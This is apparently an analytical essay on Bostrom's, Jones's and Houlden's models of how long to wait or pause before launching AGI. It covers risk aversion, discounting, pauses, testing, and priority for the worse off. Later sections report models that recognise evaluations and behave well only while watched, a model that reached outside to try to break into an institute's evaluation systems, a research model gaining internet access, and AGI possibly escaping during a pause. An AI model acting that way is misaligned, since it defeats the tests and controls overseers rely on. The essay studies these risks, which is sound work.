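In Bostrom's results, it is sometimes best to wait even when waiting makes AI hardly any safer. With a gamma of 0.26, a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 0.1% a year, the best wait is 3.1 days. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 1.9 years, although the risk falls only to 49.9%.

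These waits come from the shape of the power function near zero. A person who dies in a launch today has no further years at all, and the function gives the first few days after zero an enormous value. People therefore do better to live for a while first, so that a failed launch cannot leave them with nothing. By Bostrom's formula, they would wait about 1.7 years at a 50% risk even with no safety progress whatsoever. (His table has them launching at once in that case.)

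Suppose people follow this plan, wait 1.7 years, and then recalculate the best launch date. If they count only the years still ahead of them, their situation is the same as before, so they wait another 1.7 years. If they keep recalculating this way, they never launch, even though at a 50% risk they would be better off launching today than never launching. Bostrom's earlier models did not have this problem, because the launch threshold was the same whenever people calculated it.

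The problem disappears if people also count the years they have already lived, because another day adds little to a life of 30 years. Bostrom's example of diminishing value compares adding ten years to a life of 30 years with adding ten to a life of 1,390, which suggests that the whole life should count. But his formula counts only the years after the decision.

Adding 30 past years to every outcome changes the now-or-never results considerably:

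| Gamma | Break-even risk, counting only future years | Counting 30 past years as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 61% | 69% |
| 0.8 | 23% | 62% |
| 1 | 0% | 59% |
| 2 | 0% | 45% |

The zeros in the middle column are therefore weak evidence for extreme caution. Someone with a gamma of 1 who counted only future years would refuse a one-in-a-million chance of dying today in exchange for centuries of healthy life. People who drive to work accept small risks of death for much less. Even someone with these preferences would launch eventually. If the risk started at 50% and fell by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula implies that they would wait 13 years and then accept a risk of about 13%, because the wait would give them some more life even if the launch killed them.

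However, researchers who study how people value length of life normally ask about future years, so the estimates of gamma fit the middle column better. A person with a gamma of 0.26 for future years might have a much higher gamma for their whole life.

### Do estimates from ordinary lifespans apply to 1,400 years?

Surveys cannot measure how people would value their ninth century of life. The power function assumes that each doubling of lifespan raises the value of a life by the same proportion, whether from 20 years to 40 or from 700 to 1,400. Compared with a 40-year life, and with a gamma of 0.26 and no discounting, a life of 1,400 years is worth about 14 times as much and a life of a million years about 1,800 times as much.

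An exponential function fits ordinary lifespans almost as well as the power function but gives very different values for long ones, because it has a ceiling and extra years eventually add almost nothing. If we choose it to match a gamma of 0.26 at 40 years, both 1,400 years and a million years are worth only 4.4 times as much as 40. The break-even risk without discounting is then 77%, compared with 93% for the power function.

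Bostrom also tests an exponential function and finds waits close to those in his main results. With 10% progress and a 50% risk, people wait 7.4 years, compared with 8.4 with the power function. But he matches the two functions at the value of a successful launch, 65 discounted QALYs, rather than at the length of an ordinary life. This makes the exponential function nearly straight over the range of years people have experienced, so the test is weaker than it could be. The choice makes little difference at a 3% discount rate, because discounting reduces the value of 1,400 years to a few times that of 40. Matching the functions at an ordinary life then gives a break-even risk of 62%, close to the power function's 61%.

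People's current attitudes to long life could lead us to value extra years too little or too much. Those who say that extra decades would be worth little may be picturing frailty and the deaths of their friends, which a successful AI launch is supposed to prevent. But people may also be overlooking things that would make a very long life less valuable, such as boredom, or changing so much that the person alive in 800 years hardly seems to be them.

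### Why extra income is worth less and less

Bostrom's models don't include income. They represent a richer life only as a higher quality ratio, which he sets at 2 or 10. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) treats income as the main benefit of AI and adds longer life later. The final version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*.

Jones starts from what Americans will pay for safety. From their choices, economists put the value of a statistical life at around $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 for each year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. (His 2025 paper uses the value of a statistical life to ask how much money to spend on making AI safer.)

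He then needs a utility function that agrees with this figure. If we set today's consumption, c, to 1 and Jones's gamma to 2, the function is

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

Death has a utility of zero, and a year of life at today's income has a utility of 6. Doubling income raises the utility to 6.5, and a second doubling raises it to 6.75. No income can raise it above 7. With a gamma of 3, the ceiling is 6.5. With a gamma of 1, utility is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption, so each doubling adds 0.69 and there is no ceiling.

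This makes the quality ratios in Bostrom's models look very generous, at least for gains in money. With a gamma of 2, infinite income would make an average American's life only one sixth better, a quality ratio of 1.17. For the ratio to reach 2, launching AI would have to improve lives in ways that ordinary income does not.

*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024), which summarizes and extends Jones's paper, mentions an objection by the economist Philip Trammell that the best life money can buy improves as people invent new things. The richest person alive a thousand years ago, for example, could not buy antibiotics or a telephone. A fixed ceiling leaves this out. Advanced AI might raise the ceiling, which would also raise the acceptable risk.

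The utility function also gives implausible results for poor people. With a gamma of 2, utility is zero when consumption is a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, and negative below that, which implies that anyone living on less would be better off dead. Billions of people live on less, and almost none of them would agree. A presentist has to count them, so Jones's results are most reliable for rich countries.

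### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the simpler of Jones's two models, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year for as long as it runs, but carries a yearly chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it and afterwards stays at the income it has reached. Another year is worthwhile as long as

value of a year of life, in years of consumption < yearly growth/yearly extinction risk

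If the yearly risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 10. A year of life is worth six years' consumption at first, but its value increases as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. When a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, people should turn the AI off.

How long people run the AI depends heavily on gamma, their risk aversion over consumption. With a gamma of 1, they run it for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a gamma of 2, they stop after 4.5 years, 57% richer, having taken a 4% risk. With a gamma of 3, they stop after 2.4 years and take a 2% risk.

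If the yearly risk is 2%, the right-hand side is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should never turn the AI on, even with a gamma of 1. Jones says he made up the risks of 1% and 2%. Because the answer drops from 40 years to none between them, it offers little practical guidance to anyone whose gamma is close to 1.

### The highest acceptable one-time risk

In the second model, Jones calculates the highest risk at which adopting AI is still worthwhile, rather than assuming a value for the risk. Society either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it, and all the danger comes at the moment of adoption, as in Bostrom's now-or-never choice.

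In his model, without AI, income grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, income either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, which he calls a singularity. The death rate either stays the same or halves, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. His cutoffs are below.

| Risk aversion over consumption (gamma) | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite income | Infinite income, deaths halved |
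|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a gamma of 1 or less, infinite income has infinite utility, so any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses a gamma above 1. The highest acceptable risk falls quickly as gamma rises above 1. For 10% growth without longer life, the formula gives a maximum risk of about 10% when gamma is 1.5, a value halfway between the two he uses.

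The row for a gamma of 2 is easy to reproduce. Jones discounts future utility at a net rate of 1% a year, and deaths remove another 1% of people each year, so a constant stream of utility is worth 1/0.02, or 50, times its yearly amount. The utility lost by not being infinitely rich, which is 1/c, shrinks at the growth rate as well. The value of life without AI is therefore

7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

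With 10% growth, the value is 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or about 342, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. With infinite income, the second term disappears and the value is 350, so the cutoff is 7.1%. This is about half the 14% we might expect from a rise in utility from 6 to 7, because ordinary growth would eventually take people much of the way to the ceiling anyway.

### Why longer life matters more than money

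Halving the death rate raises the extinction risk cutoff for 10% growth from 4.9% to 29%, while infinite income raises it only to 7.1%. Jones explains the difference by saying that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Both change the chance of being alive, whereas extra income adds almost no utility when income is already high.

Houlden gives a short calculation that leaves money out almost entirely. Discounting and death together reduce the value of the future by 2% a year without AI and by 1.5% with it. If each year of life is equally good in both cases, the cutoff is

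1 − 1.5/2 = 25%

This is the same as the formula for discounted break-even risk in Bostrom's model, with a death rate that falls from 1% to 0.5% and a discount rate of 1%. The remaining few percentage points in Jones's table come from higher income.

Jones's cutoff of 29% is much lower than the figures in Bostrom's paper mostly because Jones and Bostrom expect different things of medicine, not because Jones is more cautious about extinction. If we put Bostrom's death rates, 2.5% before launch and 0.07% after it, into Jones's formula with a gamma of 2 and 10% growth, the cutoff rises to 72%.

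The people in Jones's model are also indifferent to risk over discounted years of life. We can add Bostrom's kind of risk aversion to Jones's kind by treating the totals of 325 and 458 (the second with 10% growth and halved deaths) as X0 and X1. With a gamma of 0.26 over years, the highest extinction risk people would accept falls from 29% to about 22%.

### Which of Jones's results are presentist

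Jones takes the position of a utilitarian planner who also cares about people born later. However, births enter his formula only through the difference between the discount rate and the birth rate, and he sets this difference at 1%. The discount rate could be 2% with a birth rate of 1%, or it could be 1% with no births, in which case the population consists of people alive today, who gradually die off. All the cutoffs in the table above therefore also apply to a presentist who discounts at 1%.

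Jones also considers a planner who puts more weight on the future, with a difference of −0.45% instead of 1%. If AI brings infinite income but doesn't lengthen lives, the cutoffs for acceptable extinction risk fall from 7.1% to 3.1% with a gamma of 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with a gamma of 3, because extinction destroys a future that this planner values more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the cutoffs rise to about 91%.

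A presentist could get a difference of −0.45% only with a negative discount rate, which would mean valuing later years of life more simply because they are later. Otherwise the birth rate has to exceed the discount rate, and most of the value comes from people who don't exist yet. With lower mortality and a constant birth rate, population growth in the model almost offsets the rate at which discounting and deaths reduce the value of each life, so the total value becomes very large. A presentist who doesn't favour later years can give the future the most weight by not discounting at all. The cutoff for infinite income and halved deaths is then about 52% with a gamma of 2.

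Jones checks whether the 91% depends on population growth by imagining a world where the same number of people are born every year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the number of people alive at any time, so the planner would accept a risk of up to 50%. The drop from 91% shows how much population growth raises the acceptable risk, though 50% is still very large.

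### Growth without AI, and pausing first

In Jones's simpler model, the economy grows only while AI is running. Houlden instead lets income grow by 2% a year whenever the AI is off, and spreads the extinction risk over the years of use. Running AI then brings a smaller benefit, because people still get richer when it is off. With 10% growth, a 1% yearly risk and a gamma close to 1, the optimal length of time to run it falls from 37 years to 15.

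Houlden also finds, by the same reasoning, that ordinary growth makes AI not worth using at all when gamma is 2 and the discount rate is 2%. In Jones's model, which has no ordinary growth, society would run the AI for four and a half years. But if people can have 2% growth without AI, the eight percentage points that AI adds are not worth a 1% yearly chance of death. Ordinary growth matters less if AI raises growth to 30% a year.

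Jones also considers only two options, adopting AI now or never adopting it. He acknowledges that research may make AI safer, and that it may be best to wait until no further improvement is possible before applying cutoffs like his. We can estimate how much this matters by adding Bostrom's 10% yearly safety progress to Jones's second model. With a gamma of 2, 10% growth and halved deaths, people should wait until the risk falls to about 5%, instead of adopting AI at any risk below 29%. If AI brings only faster growth, they should wait until the risk is about 1.6%.

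Houlden tests pauses in the simpler model, where AI brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. A six-month pause lowers that yearly risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only if utility rises fairly steadily with income and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. At best it raises the value of the future by 3.27%, and in other cases it lowers it by around 0.4%. Houlden is wary of taking these numbers literally, and notes that a pause without investment in safety is unlikely to make AI safer.

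Houlden then lets the planner choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. The original results included pauses of 5 and 13 years, which at the slower rate cut the yearly risk to 0.6% and 0.27%. In many cases, though, the best choice was no pause.

Those last results are unreliable. In August 2025, Houlden added a note explaining that the code had found local optima instead of global ones, meaning pauses that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones but not necessarily the best overall. With the corrected code, a pause is best in more cases, but the original table is still in the post. Such an error could hide a good pause when AI is too dangerous to use today. The AI would still be too dangerous after another month, so a search that tries only small changes would find no benefit from pausing and stop there, even if ten years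 of research would make the AI well worth using.

Houlden's pauses also cost people only money, because AI in these calculations does not lengthen anyone's life. A presentist who expects AI to cure ageing also has to count everyone who dies during the pause but would have lived to benefit from an earlier launch.

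## Fast development followed by a short pause

In most of the models so far, each year of waiting removes the same share of the extinction risk. Bostrom thinks a year of research is worth much more once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the system they have to make safe. His two-stage model therefore separates the time until AGI is technically ready from any deliberate pause before launch. He expects development time to be hard to change because it depends on technical difficulty and competition between companies, but a few company leaders or officials may be able to decide on the pause.

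While AGI is still in development, safety research lowers the risk by 5% or 10% a year, depending on the scenario. Once AGI is ready, safety progress follows the schedule he used in his calculations about changing death rates, very fast at first and then slowing in steps. The last column of the table gives the risk above which waiting longer is worthwhile. These figures come from the general launch threshold, assuming 3% discounting and a doubled quality of life. They leave out risk aversion, which would lower them somewhat.

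| Time since AGI became ready | Yearly fall in risk | Keep waiting if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| First 0.3 years | 70% | 3% |
| Next year | 25% | 12% |
| Next 5 years | 5% (10% in some scenarios) | 37% (at 5%) |
| Afterwards | 2% | 53% |

In the first few months, researchers can probe how the finished system fails while they slowly raise its capabilities, and build oversight into the system itself. By then they have solved the most obvious problems, but for the next year they still benefit from working on the real system with the help of advanced AI tools. After that, the easy problems are gone and progress returns to about its earlier pace. Eventually only fundamental research is left.

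Bostrom gives these reasons for expecting a burst of progress, but no measurements to support the rates. The burst removes 48% of the risk in 1.3 years, which would take nearly 13 years at 5% a year.

### Ten years to AGI, with and without hurrying

In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, AGI is ten years away and safety improves by 5% a year until then. If a launch today carries a 50% risk, ten years of research lower it to 30%. The first 0.3 years of the pause lower it to 21%, and the next year to 16%. Progress then drops to 5% a year, which is too slow to justify waiting longer at a 16% risk, so developers launch after a pause of 1.3 years.

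Bostrom then lets developers shorten the ten years as much as they like. For the same 50% risk, the best plan is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch. The table compares the two versions, using Bostrom's published times and risks at launch calculated from his rates.

| Risk today | Best pause if AGI takes ten years | Risk at launch | Best launch date if developers can hurry | Risk at launch |
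|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 months | 8% | 1.3 years from now | 10% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 16% | 1.3 years from now | 26% |
| 80% | 1.3 years | 25% | 7.2 years from now | 31% |
| 95% | 1.3 years | 30% | 10 years from now | 32% |

Hurrying makes the launch more dangerous in every row, but it is still the better choice in the model because people die during the extra years of development and everyone else waits longer for a better life. With a 50% risk today, the average person has a 72% chance of living to see a successful launch if developers hurry, and a 64% chance if they take the full ten years.

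Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers hurry because the burst of safety research can't start until AGI exists, and they pause because launching before the burst ends would waste the rest of it. They keep the pause short because research is much slower afterwards.

When the initial risk is 80%, the advice is less clear. The best launch date is 7.2 years away, and developers could either reach AGI in 5.9 years and pause for 1.3, or reach it in 0.9 years and pause for 6.3. The risk at launch is 31% either way, because safety research lowers the risk at the same 5% rate before AGI and after the burst. A slow approach to AGI is therefore as good as a fast one if the total time is the same.

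### If the burst is small

We can test this advice by making the burst smaller while keeping Bostrom's other assumptions. With the full burst, a 50% risk falls to 26% in 1.3 years, and developers who can hurry should launch then. If the burst cut the risk only to 36%, they should launch after about five years. Without a burst, the best launch date is about nine years away, only a year before AGI would have arrived anyway. Developers then have no special reason to pause at the end, because a year of research achieves as much before AGI as after it.

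The burst of safety progress might well be smaller if developers rush, because researchers who have had ten more years to develop tests and tools should be able to do more with the finished system in its first few months. Bostrom's calculation assumes the same burst whether AGI arrives tomorrow or after ten years of preparation.

The advice also depends on Bostrom's 2.5% death rate. At the real rate, which starts at 0.76% and rises as people age, the chance of living to see a successful launch is 73% if developers hurry and 76% if they don't. With his discounting, doubled quality of life and risk aversion included, the two plans are almost equally good. So for a 50% risk, realistic death rates remove most of the argument for hurrying, even if the burst is as large as he assumes.

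### If AGI is nearly here

There may be little development time left to shorten. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved their median date for a coding milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is AI so useful for coding that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. By the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026, all the authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

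If they are right, Bostrom's two scenarios with no development time are the most relevant, and the only remaining choice is how long to pause. The best pause is often longer in these scenarios because less safety research has been done beforehand. For an 80% risk today, the best pause is 6.3 years if AGI is ready now and 1.3 years if it is ten years away. For a 20% risk, the figures are 1.3 years and 3.6 months.

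If the burst is also weak, the best pause is longer still. With a 50% risk and AGI ready now, it is 1.3 years with the full burst, about five years with the smaller one, and 6.3 years with none. People who expect AGI very soon and doubt there will be a burst should therefore want a pause of several years, even on the presentist view.

### Launching on the evidence of tests

In another version of the model, Bostrom drops the assumption that developers know exactly how risky their system is. Developers consider the risk equally likely to start at 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety research lowers the true risk at the same rates as before.

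Developers test the system each time research removes another 20% of the remaining risk. Its chance of failing a test equals its current risk, so a system with an 80% risk fails four tests in five, and one with a 10% risk fails one in ten. A single test can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but it can indicate fairly well whether a system is very risky.

Suppose AGI is ready now. The first test comes after about two months, when the average of the seven possible risks has fallen from 50% to 40%. The developers' risk estimate drops to 24% if the system passes and rises to 64% if it fails. Further tests follow at about seven months, 20 months and six years. The gaps grow because new tests in the model depend on research, which slows down over time.

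Developers then need a policy for when to launch, not a fixed date. Bostrom finds the best policy by working backwards from a distant final date. At each earlier point, he compares the value of launching with that of waiting for more research and perhaps another test, for each set of beliefs about the risk. If AGI is ready now and later progress is 5% a year, the average waits are as follows.

| True risk when AGI is ready | Average wait with tests | Best wait if developers knew the risk |
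|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 years | Launch now |
| 20% | 2.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 4.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 7.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 99% | 8.9 years | 6.3 years |

Developers can't tell immediately that a safe system is safe, so they launch it later than they need to. But a policy that responds to test results does better than a fixed pause, which has to be the same length whether the risk is 1% or 99%.

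In this scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If later progress is 10% a year, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are better off in both cases, and across Bostrom's eight scenarios testing raises expected utility by 0.06% to 3.6%. He attributes the small gains partly to the tests being rare and insensitive, and notes that real tests could also show researchers what to work on next.

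The exact gains are doubtful, because the fixed pauses he measures them against are inconsistent with his earlier results. Without tests, only the average risk matters. The average of the seven levels is 50%, so the best fixed pauses should be the 1.3 and 4.1 years he finds for a known 50% risk, not 3.9 and 6.3. The general point that evidence is useful doesn't depend on these figures.

### When the system suspects a test

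The testing model assumes that a dangerous system fails tests at a rate that matches its risk. But a capable system might recognise a test and behave well until the test ends.

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that a model it examined before release considered the possibility that it was being evaluated in nearly all cases. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

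A system that suspects it is being tested may behave well only because of the test, or it may behave just as well in real use. Evaluators who see only good behaviour can't easily tell which, so passing a test is weaker evidence of safety than Bostrom's model assumes.

Suppose dangerous systems hide their faults in nine out of ten of the tests they would otherwise fail. After the first pass, developers should lower their estimate of the risk from 40% to only 39%, not to 24% as they would if no faults were hidden. If the system also passes the second test, developers who trust the results will put the risk at 13%, when the evidence supports about 31%. A fail means as much as before, since safe systems still rarely fail, but developers will see very few fails and may be wrongly reassured.

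Models can also mislead evaluators by cheating. In one of AISI's tests of hacking ability, a setup mistake had made the task impossible to solve, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The test measured the model's abilities rather than whether it was safe to release, but scores on either kind of test are hard to interpret if the model may have cheated.

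Better tests would help, particularly ones that a system can't distinguish from ordinary use. Researchers may also learn to read a system's intentions from its internal workings. If they can do this only after AGI arrives, that would support Bostrom's assumption of a burst of progress. If advanced systems keep getting harder to monitor, studying the finished system may help much less than he assumes.

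Bostrom says that the value of even good tests depends crucially on whether decision-makers are willing and able to let the results determine when to launch.

### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the benefits of AI. Several concern timing. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would be useful. If campaigners warn of disaster and are ignored, and no disaster follows, later warnings may be less credible.

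A pause might also push AI development into secret projects or less cooperative countries instead of stopping it. An exemption for national security could shift development from companies to the military, with less openness and more emphasis on destructive uses. If hardware and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI capabilities could jump when it ended, giving society no time to get used to weaker systems first.

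Enforcing a pause could also do harm, since a state powerful enough to do it might become more totalitarian. Badly designed rules could create paperwork without making AI safer. AI companies might respond to a campaign for a pause by playing down the risks and sidelining their safety researchers. A pause could prolong the danger from existing AI systems if more advanced ones would have helped control it.

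One commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper replied to the list point by point. The commenter argued that many of the items describe a pause that fails, and that a real pause would also stop progress in hardware and algorithms and would end only by consensus. The commenter also argued that the world economy has managed without AGI and can continue to do so, and that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without global totalitarianism, while large data centres are currently no harder to control.

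The comparison with nuclear material is a good reply to the most extreme fears about enforcement. The reply about failed pauses is weaker, because anyone who campaigns for a pause has to consider the chance of getting a bad one. But Bostrom gives no probabilities for his 14 harms, so the length of the list is weak evidence about whether a pause is worth trying.

One supporter of slowing down told Tom Reed in an interview that governments should act now, or preferably should have acted already. He thought fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be able to slow frontier development substantially. He was not very worried about the economic effects of a slowdown, since people are still far from making full use of existing models. He also pointed out that developers notice when an experiment produces a weak model and can try again, but a serious enough alignment failure may be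 irreversible.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that safety research takes time and that developers need enough time for it at each stage of AI development. This conflicts with Bostrom's advice to save the pause for the end, unless safety research achieves the most in the last stage.

### If a pause becomes permanent

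On the presentist view, one of the worst outcomes Bostrom lists is a short pause that turns into a permanent ban, because everyone now alive would die at about the usual age. Officials might keep extending the pause without ever deciding to make it permanent.

We can use his model to work out how likely the pause would have to be to become permanent before it stopped being worthwhile. Suppose AGI is ready now, and the choice is between launching immediately and pausing for 1.3 years. If launching immediately carries a 50% risk of extinction, the pause is worthwhile as long as the chance that it never ends is below 67%, under Bostrom's main assumptions about discounting, quality of life and risk aversion. If people care only about how long they live and don't discount the future, the limit is 31%. For a 20% risk of extinction, the limits are 14% and 8%.

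When AI is very dangerous, even a large chance that a pause would become a permanent ban doesn't justify skipping the pause. That chance matters much more to the decision when the risk from AI is lower.

Bostrom thinks this chance depends on who imposes the pause. He most favours a pause by a leading developer, which would use up some of its lead over competitors, because the pause would end by itself when they caught up. A government moratorium could last longer, especially if it came from a political movement that had turned people against superintelligence altogether. An international ban might prevent a military race if countries could verify it, but if it lasted too long, there would be nowhere for development to continue. He also suggests a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the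 biggest data centres are idle.

He estimates any one developer's current lead at a few months. A pause of 3.6 months would lower a 50% risk to 35%, and the full 1.3 years would lower it to 26%. By his rates, a leader acting alone could therefore get more than half the benefit of the burst, but the rest would require cooperation from competitors or governments.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers made some very short pauses in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would stop some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

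According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

AISI paused its riskiest tests of hacking ability after AI agents took sustained action against real people during one of them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluations.

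These pauses show that an organisation can stop, fix a specific problem and start again. But they are weak evidence about the pause Bostrom recommends, which comes between AGI and launch and lasts for months or years. Even at his fastest rate of safety progress, an 11-day pause would lower a 50% risk only to about 48%.

The September pause also points to a danger missing from his model. The model assumes that AGI can't hurt anyone until developers launch it, but it could escape or cause harm while they are still studying it. With AGI ready now and a 50% risk, the year of research that follows the first 0.3 years raises the chance of a safe launch from 65% to 74%. A 12% chance that the system would escape and kill everyone during that year would cancel the gain, even without counting the people who died of other causes in that time.

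## Differences between people, and who should decide

The best launch date for the average person is too late for some people and too early for others. Because of age alone, a healthy 20-year-old may do best if the launch is delayed for decades, while an 80-year-old often does best with a launch today. Bostrom adds that people who are sick, poor or miserable should also prefer earlier dates than those who are healthy and comfortable.

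Poverty matters because a successful launch could improve a poor person's life more. Suppose two people have the same death rate and a 3% discount rate, but a successful launch would make life ten times as good for one and 1.25 times as good for the other. If the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of 4.1 years for the first person and 9.2 years for the second.

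This assumes that the benefits reach poor people. Bostrom mentions that the country leading AI development might gain more than others, but leaves such questions out of his paper. If a poor person never received the treatments and their life did not improve in other ways, launch would only endanger them, so it would be best for them if it never happened.

What people say they want may also differ from what is in their interest. Bostrom notes that groups may disagree about how dangerous AI is, and that some people want AGI early for glory, profit or influence. Those motives could matter a lot if a few company heads and officials make the decision. If only their own health and comfort counted, these decision-makers should want to wait. In a footnote, Bostrom considers the danger that they would wait forever. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may prefer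 to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless a single developer or international body controlled the timing.

### Extra weight for the worse off

Prioritarians think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. This is separate from the diminishing value of money or years. A hundred dollars usually benefits a poor person more than a rich one, but in Bostrom's example the rich person has run out of cash and needs a taxi home, so both would benefit equally. A prioritarian would still give the money to the poor person.

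Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off shortens the best delay before launch. They have less to lose if a launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and the old and sick may not live long enough to benefit from a later, safer launch. People in poor countries are younger on average, which favors waiting, but Bostrom points out that they still have fewer years left to live. The gap in life expectancy at birth between the richest and poorest countries can exceed 25 years, and the difference in age only partly offsets it.

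He does not calculate by how much priority would shorten the delay. In the model that counts only length of life, we can estimate the effect by giving some people's death rates more weight in the average. People over 60 are roughly a seventh of the world's population and account for roughly two thirds of deaths. With safety progress of 10% a year and equal weights, the launch threshold at today's death rate of 0.76% is 6.1%. Doubling the weight of everyone over 60 raises the threshold to 8.9%, and multiplying their weight by ten raises it to 17.5%.

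Even the last figure is below the 18.6% that Bostrom gets with equal weights and a much higher death rate of 2.5%. His main results therefore already favor an earlier launch than a very strong priority for older people would.

### Four ways to count lifespan

It is debatable whether older people are worse off in the relevant sense. Bostrom considers four ways the length of a person's life might make them better or worse off.

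| What makes a person better off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| More years left | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| More years already lived | The young | Later |
| A longer life in total | Depends on medical progress | Earlier in rich countries, according to Bostrom |
| Reaching about 70, with little gain afterwards | People who have not reached 70 | Much later |

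Counting only the years left can give strange results. By that measure, a 25-year-old with a fatal disease and five years to live is better off than a 90-year-old with four, though most people would surely call the 25-year-old the unlucky one.

Bostrom argues against counting the years a person has already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill each of them at age 30, and a single dose of medicine that would let one of them live to 50. He thinks the 10-year-old has no stronger claim to it merely for having lived fewer years. That seems right, and it suggests that what matters is how long the whole life will be.

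Bostrom finds total lifespan more plausible than years already lived, but it less clearly favours an early launch. He expects young people in rich countries to live longer in total than most older people, because they will benefit from decades of medical progress. But older people have already survived the dangers that kill some people early. The table shows the age people in a rich country can expect to reach, based on the remaining lifespans from the earlier comparison of age groups, plus one or two years for each decade they have left.

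| Age now | No further progress | One year gained per decade | Two years gained per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 86 | 92 |
| 40 | 80 | 84 | 88 |
| 60 | 82 | 84 | 86 |
| 80 | 89 | 90 | 91 |

If life expectancy stops rising, the young have the shortest total lifespans and deserve the extra weight, which favours delay. If it rises by two years per decade, 60-year-olds are worst off and Bostrom's conclusion holds. The differences are small in both cases. A 20-year-old has nearly seven times as many years left as an 80-year-old, but their total lifespans differ by little more than a tenth, so this measure should not change the launch date much.

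If a cure for ageing arrived in 25 years without AGI, the differences between young and old would be enormous, because most of today's 20-year-olds would live to receive it and almost no 80-year-olds would. Bostrom says this would strengthen the case for an early launch, since the people who would miss the cure would be so much worse off. But it would also give the young far more to lose. In a now-or-never choice, a 20-year-old with a 97% chance of surviving until the cure, and 1,400 years of life after it, should accept a risk of only about 1%, while an 80-year-old should accept more than 99%. Giving priority to the worse off would then expose the young to a danger that they have almost no self-interested reason to accept.

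Bostrom also judges who is worse off by how long people would live without AGI. A prioritarian could instead judge by how long their lives turn out to be, and children who died in a failed launch would have the shortest lives. Suppose each doubling of a life's total length counts equally. A 10-year-old who would otherwise reach 80 loses three doublings if the launch fails, while an 80-year-old who would otherwise reach 89 loses less than a sixth of one. A successful launch gives each of them about four doublings. The break-even risk is then 58% for the child and 96% for the older person, compared with 95% and 99% if every year counts equally. On this version, giving priority to people with short lives favors caution about launching.

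### Are seventy years enough?

The fourth view, the "full cup" view, holds that a life is full after about seventy years, so dying earlier is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. Bostrom accepts that this view would justify a significantly longer delay, because it reduces the value of success and gives more weight to the young, who also have the most to lose.

Counting years after age 70 for nothing has a very large effect on the acceptable risk. A 30-year-old in a rich country can expect to live about 37.5 of the 40 years before age 70, and a successful launch would raise this only to 39.4. The break-even risk is about 5% if quality of life stays the same and 52% if it doubles. People over 70 would have nothing at stake, so the best launch date would depend only on younger people.

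Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks it confuses old age with the conditions that usually come with it, such as illness, loneliness and loss of independence. A successful launch is supposed to remove many of these. He also cites the 1998 study in which most hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up little or none of their remaining time for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them consistently underestimated this reluctance.

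This is a strong case against the claim that life after 70 is worth little to the person living it. If very ill people in their eighties value another year so highly, healthy people of the same age presumably do too.

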